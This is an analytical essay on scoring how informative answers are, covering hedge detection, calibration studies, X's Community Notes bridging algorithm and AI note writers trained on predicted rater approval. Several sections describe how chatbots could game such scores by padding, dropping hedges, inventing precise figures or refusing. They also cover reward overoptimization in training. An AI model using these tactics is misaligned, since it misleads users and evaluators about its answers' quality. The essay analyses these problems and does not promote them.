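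Trained models can use the context to recognize hedges. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, tested several models on people's retellings of a Road Runner cartoon from memory. BERT, a small language model, reached an F1 of 0.91 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after training on labeled stories. GPT-4o reached 0.71 when the prompt included three worked examples and 0.54 without them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do as judges.

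Detectors also need testing on the kind of text they will be applied to. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) set out to study whether programs trained on the competition data would work on other text, such as arguments about genetically modified food. But even a perfect hedge detector would rate the pay answer higher, because "had an impact on" isn't a hedge.

### How much an answer rules out

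Sentence-level specificity scoring rates each sentence from general to specific, for example by checking for names, dates and numbers. It is quick and doesn't require the question. But without the question, the program can't check whether those details answer it, so "7 percent" makes the pay answer look specific.

A measure based on information content asks how far the answer would shift a reader's beliefs about the question. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of p before reading the answer and q afterwards. The information she gains, in bits, is:

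q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose she has heard about mass layoffs and thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the true change lies between a 3.5 percent loss and a 2 percent gain. If the range answer made her certain that it does, q would be 1, the formula would reduce to log₂(1/p), and she would gain 2 bits. If she takes "probably" to mean 80 percent, she gains 0.96 bits, so the hedge removes about half of the information. She still learns more about jobs than she would from the unhedged pay answer, which gives her no information about them, assuming she doesn't infer anything from the raise.

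The result depends on what the reader believed beforehand, and the formula doesn't account for whether the answer is true. A reader who gave a 2 percent chance to "the law eliminated half of all fast-food jobs" and then came to believe it completely would gain 5.6 bits of misinformation.

For this reason, in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) score accuracy and informativeness separately. They took 12,452 factual questions and had a language model write correct answers at several levels of detail. For example, the actress Fiona Lewis was born in Westcliff-on-Sea, which is in Essex, England, so the town, the county and the country all count as accurate answers to where she was born. An answer at level i, where level 1 is the most specific, gets an informativeness score of e^(−λ(i−1)), and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ at 0.5, the town scores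 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37. They treat "Earth" as a trivial answer, since someone could give it without knowing who Fiona Lewis is.

They also used these questions to test a method that makes models' answers less specific when they are uncertain. When asked for Mark Bils's date of birth several times, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all in 1958. A second step keeps only what the answers have in common, leaving the correct answer, "1958". The method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. Without it, the models tended to give specific answers that were often wrong. The less specific answers were better here because they reflected the models' uncertainty.

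The method needs a known correct answer. Economists still disagree about California's job losses, so nobody can say which figure belongs at the top level.

### Checking for missing facts

A checklist can reveal omissions that no analysis of an answer's wording would. Before reading any answers, someone who knows the subject lists the facts that a full answer should contain. A person or a language model then checks whether the answer entails each fact, and the score is the share of facts that it does. In the Berlin dispute, readers could use the IPCC's full report in roughly this way to see which findings the summary had left out.

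A checklist for the wage question might have three items: the range of credible estimates for jobs, whether researchers agree, and what period the estimates cover. The range answer includes the first two but not the period, and the pay answer includes none. The test should be strict about entailment, or "employment changed" might get credit for the first item.

The scores depend heavily on which items are on the list. A supporter of the law might argue that a full answer should also mention the raise in pay. Adding that item would lower the range answer's score from 67 to 50 percent and raise the pay answer's from 0 to 25 percent. People from opposing sides could write the list together, but they would need a rule that lets either side add a relevant fact without the other's consent. If both sides had to approve every item, the list could leave out the same awkward facts that the answers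 do.

### Did the speaker answer?

Researchers who study political interviews ask whether the speaker answered the question. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Peter Bull reporting that politicians gave explicit replies to 39 to 46 percent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 percent for other people.

Thomas and colleagues organized a competition on detecting evasion automatically. They collected 287 interviews with four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden, and used ChatGPT to split multi-part questions. Annotators then labeled 3,445 question-answer pairs. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), by one of the competing teams, describes how nine types of answer fit under three broader labels. The examples here are invented replies to "Did the law cost jobs?"

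| Label | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "Yes, about 3 percent of them." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "Ask the cooks who are looking for work." |
| Ambivalent | General | "It had an impact on the labor market." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | "It did in San Diego." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "Jobs matter, and so does the raise people got." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "My opponent has never worked in a kitchen." |
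| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I won't comment on that." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean full-time jobs?" |

The range answer is a clear reply. The pay answer is ambivalent, but its first sentence is general and its second is a deflection. Annotators also found these two types hard to tell apart. Thomas and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.56 for telling general answers from deflections.

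The best program scored 0.89 on the three labels and 0.68 on the nine types. These are F1 scores averaged over the categories, so rare types count as much as common ones. The top five programs on the three labels all relied on prompting large language models. The winner identified the type of evasion first and worked out the broader label from that.

These programs still mistake evasive answers for clear replies. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes the runner-up and examines 76 errors made by a version of it that used a different language model. That version marked an ambivalent answer as a clear reply in 55 percent of the errors, and a clear reply as ambivalent in 29 percent. Kawada attributes the second kind of error to hedges in the wording.

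The labels also don't distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. "I don't know" counts as a clear non-reply whether or not the speaker knows, and a lie can count as a clear reply.

### When a hedge is warranted

A hedge is useful if it warns readers that an answer is more likely to be wrong. To test this, a researcher needs many answers of known accuracy, so she can check whether the hedged ones are wrong more often.

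In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this with five language models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B. They asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then judged whether each answer was correct and how uncertain it sounded.

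The models gave 75.3 percent of their wrong answers without a hedge. They still hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7 percent compared with 11.1 percent), and hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 percent compared with 40.2 percent).

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every wrong answer is more hedged than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

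The hedging rates are enough to work out a rough version:

| Random pair | Probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer is hedged | 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.220 | 1 |
| Both are hedged, or neither is | 0.697 | ½ |
| Only the right answer is hedged | 0.753 × 0.111 = 0.084 | 0 |

This comes to 0.220 + 0.697/2, or about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a scale with three levels of uncertainty. The score is close to chance mainly because about 70 percent of pairs are ties, usually with no hedge on either side. A model that rarely hedges can't score well, even if it hedges only when it is wrong.

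When questions were missing details, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the full questions. But they hedged 27.3 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3 percent of the wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 75.3 percent figure depends on a strict definition of hedging. The scoring rules put words like "likely" and "generally" at the same middle level as a plain statement, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained weak hedges. The "probably" in the range answer might not have counted as a hedge either. The two raters also disagreed often at first (kappa was 0.498) and matched perfectly only after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

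AUROC measures only whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, not whether a hedge has the right strength. To measure strength, researchers have to collect all the claims a model calls "likely" and count how many are true, as they could for the IPCC's "likely" claims.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models use terms for likelihood in an order that matches the probabilities. They gave nine models simulated predictions, such as the chance of a flood, and asked for the best of seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A model's score fell when it used a term that meant "more likely" for a lower probability. The models usually chose the same term when asked again, but their terms often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. Changing the subject alone, for instance from floods to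 gambling, could change the scores.

Political questions are harder to test, because many have no answer key and researchers need some other estimate of how strong the evidence is.

### How to get a good score without saying more

A writer can score better on these measures without writing a more informative answer. For example, the pay answer could open with "On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour at fast-food chains with more than 60 locations nationwide." This sentence is accurate but doesn't help answer the question about jobs.

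| Measure | Range answer | Pay answer | Padded pay answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, from a list including "probably" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers in the text | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Information about jobs, in bits | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Checklist items covered | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Evasion label | Clear reply | Ambivalent | Ambivalent |

Padding makes an answer score as more specific when a program measures specificity by counting numbers. It might also persuade a judge who looks for substance. Thomas and colleagues list verbosity and rhetorical padding among the techniques politicians use to put off a commitment.

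Dividing by length can make this worse. "The law may have affected employment" has one hedge in six words, or about 17 per 100. Adding the sentence about April 1 before it lowers the rate to about 3 per 100, though the claim about employment is just as vague. Raw counts have the opposite problem, because a long, careful answer usually contains more hedges than a short one.

Checklists also favor long answers, because a writer can cover every item by including everything remotely relevant, even if this makes the answer hard to find. A word limit makes this harder to do, since irrelevant facts take space from useful ones. Researchers can also limit comparisons to answers of similar length.

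Length is a poor measure of how much information an answer contains. *InFact* (2025) points out that one answer can be wordier than another and still refer to the same thing. Sadi and colleagues had planned to score how complete some medical answers were, but measured their length instead. They found that the models wrote about 45 percent more when users said who they were, for example a patient or a physician, but couldn't tell whether the extra text helped.

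A chatbot can also improve its scores without padding its answers. Deleting "probably" from the range answer gives it a perfect hedge score but makes it overconfident. Inventing a precise figure raises the answer's measured information content unless someone checks the facts. If the scoring penalizes only answers labeled "ambivalent," a chatbot can avoid the penalty by refusing to answer.

A model can also score well on calibration measures without being well calibrated. If it hedged every answer, its share of unhedged errors would fall from 75.3 percent to zero. But its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because every pair would tie, so reporting both numbers would reveal the blanket hedging. A model that called everything "about as likely as not" would never put its terms in the wrong order, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues deduct points when a model doesn't use all seven terms.

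## Community Notes: do notes approved by both sides say less?

The bridging algorithm behind Community Notes could make X's fact-checking less informative by leaving accurate but contested notes unpublished, or by favoring notes with vaguer wording. Researchers have documented the unpublished notes thoroughly, but there is almost no direct evidence on whether the algorithm favors vaguer wording.

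### How X picks the notes it shows

Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). X doesn't ask about their politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings alone, by fitting this model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes favorably, and i_u is a particular rater's generosity. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line that runs roughly from the political left to the political right. If both are on the same side, the product f_u f_n is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note's intercept, i_n, is the approval that generosity and politics can't explain.

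In the basic version, a note is rated Helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or lower. Any other note stays at "Needs More Ratings", even if it has hundreds of ratings. X usually freezes a note's status after two weeks, according to Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo's *Community Notes* (2025).

Suppose 15 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning people rate two notes, and everyone rates each note either Helpful or Not Helpful:

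| | Left: Helpful | Right: Helpful | All raters | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 15 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 85% | 0.4 |
| Note B | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.5 |

To get the intercepts, let μ + i_u be 0.3 for everyone, and let f_u be −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones. Note A averages 1.0 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so:

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1.0

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.4

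Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.4, and subtracting them gives f_n = −0.3, which puts the note on the left. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides, so its f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.5.

Note A has more support overall, but Note B has the higher intercept. Before March 2022, X used a form of majority rule that required at least 84 percent of ratings to be positive. Under that rule, X would have shown Note A but not Note B.

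The real algorithm also penalizes large values when fitting the model, which is called regularization. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model explains approval by politics where possible. With the other numbers held fixed, these penalties lower Note A's intercept to 0.396, just short of the threshold, and Note B's to 0.495. X's full system also runs further checks and several versions of the model for different regions and topics.

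In this example, the intercept is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.3. It penalizes one-sided support less than the lower-of-two scores in the entailment argument do, because strong support on one side can partly make up for weak support on the other. But once everyone on the writer's own side rates a note Helpful, the writer can raise the intercept only by winning over the other side. Rewriting Note A into Note B lowers the rating by 0.2 on the left and raises it by 0.4 on the right, so the intercept rises by 0.1.

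The formula doesn't require Note B to be vaguer. Note B might instead have a better source or a less insulting tone. Raters can also mark a note down for leaving things out, because X asks for their reasons and lists "missing key points" as an option. This was among the most common reasons for unhelpful ratings in *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of notes on about 105,000 posts.

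### Accurate notes that never appear

In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that X showed only 11.5 percent of 1.8 million notes. The share of notes with Helpful status has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

The share also depends heavily on the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, used keywords to sort about a fifth of 2.3 million notes by subject:

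| Topic | Notes | Share shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

These rates don't prove that the algorithm hides good notes, since people may write worse notes about elections than about scams. But in *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) judged 11 of the 25 most-voted notes about the 2024 US elections accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. Stewart and colleagues cite a larger count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74 percent of accurate notes on election misinformation never appeared.

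The clearest case comes from Los Angeles. After the mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates sixty seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes and the incumbent, Karen Bass, received 12,850. The Trump administration's US Attorney in Los Angeles also called the claim false.

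DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, and eight defended it. None reached Helpful status. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. DiResta downloaded the data on June 10, when X could still have changed the status of many notes. However, a correction that arrives a week late misses most of a post's readers.

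This case shows that a specific, easily checked correction can fail, but a vaguer one might not have passed either, since the notes on the other side also failed.

### Other reasons why notes stall

Some posts may lack a note because their claims are hard to check, not only because of political disagreement. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on which someone had proposed a note. They asked 382 people how hard each claim would be to check. X had shown a note on 9.3 percent of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0 percent of those judged hardest.

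Volunteers wrote as many notes about hard claims as about easy ones, but each extra point on the five-point difficulty scale went with about six fewer ratings on the post's leading note. The number of Not Helpful ratings didn't rise, so many raters seem to have skipped the hard claims instead of fighting over them. The two people who judged each post's difficulty often disagreed, which makes the scores noisy, but this kind of noise usually hides a pattern rather than creating one.

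Detailed notes can take more work to rate. If raters skip them for that reason, the notes that are shown could end up less specific even without political pressure.

Raters may be divided by more than party. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second dimension of disagreement to the model, it predicted ratings better. They interpret this dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, although they did not measure trust directly. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters by politics, X had shown 71.5 percent of those that also barely divided raters on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most on it. Some notes in the second group may just be less helpful, since their intercepts were low with either model. Still, a writer could apparently satisfy both left and right without satisfying people who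 distrust the source.

The number and mix of ratings also affect whether a note is shown. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes simulations in which it was known which notes were helpful. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to show about 1 percent of the helpful notes. With sparser ratings, it failed to show more than 40 percent of them.

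### Notes that appear and then vanish

A note can also lose Helpful status after X shows it, because the algorithm keeps counting new ratings. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had shown between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2 percent later disappeared. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear, while those on economic and scientific posts were less likely to.

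Ratings per quarter hour jumped by 39 percent when a note appeared. People whose past ratings resembled the writer's became more favorable, while people whose ratings usually opposed the writer's became less favorable. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposed group, the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared went up.

Removing a note's harshest critics would raise almost any note's score, so the increase alone is weak evidence. The notes that disappeared gained more than those that stayed up, which is stronger evidence. Critics can also organize against a note. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and urged followers to vote down the note on the post. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared.

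### Is the wording of shown notes vaguer?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the specificity of shown notes with that of similar stalled notes, though several come close.

Comparing all shown notes with all stalled ones would be misleading, because the two groups may cover different topics. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the vocabulary of published notes that both sides liked with published notes that leaned to one side. The words most typical of the notes both sides liked included "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop". They attribute this mainly to topic, and they didn't test wording or tone.

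As a made-up example, suppose notes on scams contain 8 relevant facts on average whether or not X shows them, while notes on elections contain 4 if shown and 5 if stalled. If scams make up 80 percent of shown notes and 30 percent of stalled ones, the shown notes average 7.2 facts and the stalled ones 5.9. The shown notes would look more specific overall, even though the algorithm favored vaguer notes on elections.

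Comparing notes from before and after the bridging algorithm was introduced avoids some of this problem. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri made this comparison in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, using 8,805 notes from July 2021 to September 2022. The notes' estimated positions became less polarized. Because the model infers a note's position from its ratings, not its text, blander notes could explain this change, but so could fairer notes or less partisan raters.

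Outside evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. A note's score was the percentage of evaluators who found it helpful minus the percentage who didn't. The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). If the new rule had quickly made notes emptier, and readers minded, the score should have fallen, so this is weak evidence against a large early decline in quality. The researchers sampled notes whether or not X showed them, so the scores are little evidence about the notes it did show.

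*Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) comes closest to testing wording directly. It used a trained classifier to find 23 persuasion techniques, including "Obfuscation-Vagueness", in about 2 million notes. Notes with "Obfuscation-Vagueness" had slightly higher average ratings than notes without it. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.085, so a random note with the technique would outscore a random note without it about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for an even split.

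That is in the direction the worry predicts, but I would not conclude much from it.

The averages don't separate left from right, so Note A would rank above Note B. The comparison also mixes topics, and obfuscation isn't quite the same as making a claim that rules out little. Oversimplifying consequences had a much larger positive effect (0.255), so raters may just like simple stories.

Other studies suggest that raters on both sides want more in a note. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) compared notes with and without links to outside sources. According to Andreou and Sirivianos's summary, a link made the odds of a helpful rating 2.33 times higher, but links to sources strongly biased toward either side were less effective than other links. The study controlled for length, reading difficulty and sentiment, but not specificity.

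Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, ran an experiment in which people wrote notes alone and then revised them with a partner. Separate groups of Democrats, Republicans and experts rated the notes. Ratings from all three groups rose more for notes that gained more words and links during revision. Longer notes aren't necessarily more informative, but if both parties preferred notes that made few definite claims, the added material should have reduced support somewhat.

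The partners' notes grew less and improved less when each partner could see the other's party. The smaller improvement also appeared when both partners belonged to the same party, so people cutting whatever an opponent could dislike does not fully explain it.

De la Fuente and colleagues also reviewed 50 of the notes with the most helpful ratings. More than three-quarters of them addressed the post's claim and gave important context. Popular notes therefore usually have substance, but without a matching set of stalled notes, we can't tell whether the stalled ones contained more.

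Human writers may not be trying very hard to please both sides. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71 percent of notes fell on their author's own side of the political line, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. X's incentives are also fairly mild. According to Stewart and colleagues, writers lose standing when a note gets Not Helpful status, but they need only 4 percent of their notes to reach Helpful status to get extra privileges as a "Top Writer". A volunteer can therefore keep writing blunt notes that get neither status, while training on predicted ratings would push an AI note writer harder to change how it writes.

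### Comparing notes on the same post

Many posts attract several notes, so researchers could run a much better test by comparing the specificity of a shown note and a stalled note on the same post. The topic, the claim and much of the audience would then be the same for both notes.

Xing and colleagues found 4,557 posts with at least one Helpful and one Not Helpful note. Those pairs aren't ideal, because a note that both sides reject may just be bad. The notes that remained at "Needs More Ratings" matter most here, but they removed those from their dataset. Researchers can recover them, because X publishes the text, ratings and status history of its notes.

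The test should include only pairs in which both notes make the same correction and independent checkers find both accurate. Some notes argue that a post needs no correction, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 69 percent of posts had notes that disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Both notes in a pair should also have enough ratings from each side before X showed either one. Otherwise, one note might have gone unshown because it came late, and the shown note would have extra ratings from people who saw it on the post.

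Judges who don't know which note X showed would then score each one against a checklist. For the Los Angeles rumor, the list might ask whether the note establishes that Pratt received votes in that count, how many he received, why the screenshot showed zero and where readers can check. Compare these two possible notes:

- "Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates. The screenshot shows the minute before the feed added his votes."
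- "Vote totals update at different times, so screenshots of early results can be misleading."

Both notes are true. The one with the number covers three of the four items. The other covers at most one, and someone who believes the rumor could accept that note without changing their mind.

If specificity made no difference, the shown note would be the less specific one in about half the pairs, excluding ties. With 400 pairs, that share would then fall between 45 and 55 percent about 19 times in 20. A share of 60 percent on political posts would be good evidence that shown notes tend to be vaguer. Researchers should run the same test on posts about scams. If the shown notes were vaguer there too, raters probably just prefer simple notes, whatever their politics.

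The ratings could also show who objects to the detail. If specific notes lose support mainly among people who usually disagree with the writer, those notes should have factors further from zero and lower intercepts. If everyone rates them lower, only their intercepts should fall.

Notes on the same post can still differ in tone, sources and length. An experiment could isolate the effect of a note's most specific fact by randomly assigning Democrats and Republicans to rate either the full note or a copy without that fact. However, paid participants may rate notes differently from X's volunteers.

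Neither approach would show whether writers learn to be vague. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same writers over time and check whether their notes become less specific after several specific ones fail to gain approval.

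## AI note writers trained on cross-group ratings

Developers who want an AI note writer to win approval can generate many drafts and submit only the most promising one, or train the model on past ratings to write such drafts itself. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the notes X showed in the first three weeks of May 2026.

### Predicted approval as a reward

Li and colleagues proposed the training method in June 2025 and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. In RLCF, the reward model would instead predict the ratings that X users with different views would give a draft note. The bridging algorithm would combine these predictions into an intercept, which would be the writing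 model's reward. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, from 2026, uses the same name for training on citations, which doesn't require opposed groups to agree.)

Suppose a post claims that California's wage law wiped out half of all fast-food jobs, and a model writes two drafts:

| Draft note | Left | Right | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Estimates run from a 3.5 percent loss of jobs to a small gain." | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
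| "Researchers disagree about the law's effect on jobs." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The predicted ratings are invented, and the intercept is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.3, as in the earlier example. Training on this reward would make the model write the second kind of note more often, even though that kind of note gives someone who believes the post no reason to stop believing it.

The vaguer draft could win for two reasons. Real raters might prefer it, in which case the reward model's prediction is correct and the problem is that approval is a poor goal. Or real raters might find the note useless, in which case the prediction is wrong. Collecting fresh ratings can fix only the second problem.

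Li and colleagues' warning that naive training would lead to a "safe, bland optimum" is a prediction, with no experiment behind it.

### How the pressure grows

The mildest way to optimize for approval is best-of-n selection, which means writing n drafts, scoring each and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 3 drafts averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5.

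Selection also shifts any trait that is correlated with the score. Let ρ be the correlation between predicted score and specificity among a model's drafts, and let m be the average advantage of the best draft. If both traits follow a bell curve, then:

expected change in specificity = ρ × m standard deviations

Suppose the correlation ρ between a draft's specificity and its score is −0.2, so that more specific drafts tend to score slightly worse. Picking the best of 3 drafts would then make the chosen note 0.17 standard deviations less specific, and picking the best of 100 would make it 0.5 less specific. If ρwere +0.2, selection would make notes more specific by the same amounts. Optimization pressure therefore makes notes vaguer only if ρ is negative, and someone would have to measure ρ to find out.

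Best-of-n can only choose among drafts the model already writes, whereas training can make perfectly inoffensive platitudes the model's usual style. If one draft in 1,000 is such a platitude, a batch of 3 has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 100 has about a 10 percent chance.

Training also favors outputs that the reward model mistakenly overrates, a problem researchers call reward overoptimization. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), which builds on work by Gao and colleagues, gives an example. The researchers trained one model to propose improvements to language models, using a second model's predictions of how well each proposal would work as the reward. When they left the predictor unchanged, the gap between predicted and real reward rose sharply after 64 training steps and reached about 2.0 by step 96. One type of proposal,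 which the predictor apparently overrated, grew from 30 to 79 percent of all proposals.

When the researchers regularly updated the predictor with real results, the gap stayed below 1 and had fallen to 0.17 by step 128. X could similarly update a reward model with new ratings, which would stop a writer from exploiting false predictions about what raters like. But if raters do like vague notes, a more accurate reward model would just train the writer to be vague more efficiently.

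### Picking the best of 100 drafts

*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested best-of-n selection with a simulated jury. For each post, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that combined notes people had already proposed. A filter removed drafts that were argumentative or speculative, exceeded 280 characters, or contained broken or new links. A neural network developed with 2.1 million real ratings then predicted how a random sample of raters would respond to each remaining draft. The bridging algorithm turned these predictions into scores, and the top-scoring draft became the "Supernote".

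The researchers asked 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time and rated Supernotes higher for addressing the post's key claims and giving important context, so the notes didn't strike them as empty. The researchers had chosen posts where their model predicted that the Supernote would do better, which somewhat favored the Supernotes.

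That experiment tests the whole system, including the step that merges several notes into one. To isolate the jury's effect, the researchers had 20 more people compare the Supernote with a random draft by the same model. These participants chose the Supernote 61.5 percent of the time. But they judged only which note was more helpful, so the result doesn't show whether the jury's favorite covered more or less than the average draft.

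One of their examples shows how hard this can be to judge. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of people if voters reelected him. According to one existing note, which cited the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans, presidents lack this authority and Biden couldn't keep the promise. Another mentioned his administration's plan to ban medical debt from credit reports.

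The Supernote combined them. It said that Biden couldn't cancel the debt "unilaterally" and then described the plan for credit reports. "Unilaterally" weakens the claim about his authority but arguably makes it more accurate, since Congress could pass a law. The sentence about credit reports is true and gives his supporters something to like, but it doesn't address whether he could cancel the debt. The Supernote also omits the blunt conclusion that he couldn't keep his promise. It would score higher on a count of facts, but a reader who wanted to know whether the promise was realistic might have preferred the plainer note.

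### Inside X's own AI writer

The people who run Community Notes built its largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, at SpaceXAI, the company behind the language model Grok. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. From June 2 to June 29, 2026, it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached Helpful status.

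It gets posts from four feeds, which range from a small one of posts that several users have asked for notes on to a very large one that needs much weaker signs of interest. This is what happened to posts in the largest feed over those four weeks:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the post-selection model | 116,649 |
| Got a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted | 8,981 |
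| Had a note reach Helpful status | 946 |

The post-selection model predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from any writer. It uses the post's text, its engagement, and its author's history, including past notes on that author's posts. Post selection is the clearest place where the system could favor safe topics, because notes on scams reach Helpful status far more often than notes on elections. A model trained on past outcomes could learn to skip election posts even when they are false.

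Miller and colleagues report that the largest feed contained 73.4 percent of the posts on which a human's note reached Helpful status, and that 55.8 percent remained after selection. The model therefore keeps most of the posts where approval is possible, but the figures don't measure what happens to posts like those about the Los Angeles mayoral count, where accurate notes failed.

Two models then research each remaining post, and each model writes up to three drafts. One is Grok 4.20 with a detailed prompt. The other, CN Grok, was further trained on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. This is the closest thing to RLCF in everyday use, although Miller and colleagues don't specify the reward. If past raters preferred softer wording, CN Grok could have learned to use it.

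A small text classifier called ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. Checking that a note addresses the claims should count against vague notes, but checking for opinions could count against a firm conclusion that sounds like one, such as "he can't keep this promise". Picking from three drafts also puts much less selection pressure on the notes than picking from 100.

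Next come the filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another customized Grok model, trained to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status. It could remove specific notes on divided topics.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares a note with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. It has instructions to reject only notes that repeat an identifiable mistake, but "too contested" could look like one.
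- The Screenshot Rejector checks whether the cited pages support what a note claims about a photo or video. It should favor notes with real evidence.

On the largest feed, fewer than one in eight posts with a draft ended up with a submitted note. The strongest selection on wording may therefore happen between drafting and submission, before human raters see the note.

Once a note has three ratings, a deletion model starts checking whether it is likely to succeed and removes it if not. The first few ratings on a contested note might come mostly from one side. The deletion model could compensate for this because it accounts for the raters' viewpoints and uses a higher confidence threshold for deleting notes with only three or four ratings. The Community Writer also makes new attempts after one hour and three hours if a submitted note hasn't succeeded. A new attempt could add a better source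 or remove whatever people objected to.

X's rules for AI writers add another incentive. An account's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all its notes that have had a fair chance to collect ratings. Suppose a writer that covers only scams has a 20 percent hit rate, which allows 500 notes a day. If it starts writing equally often about elections, where its hit rate is 8 percent, its overall rate falls to 14 percent and its quota to 170, even if all its election notes are accurate.

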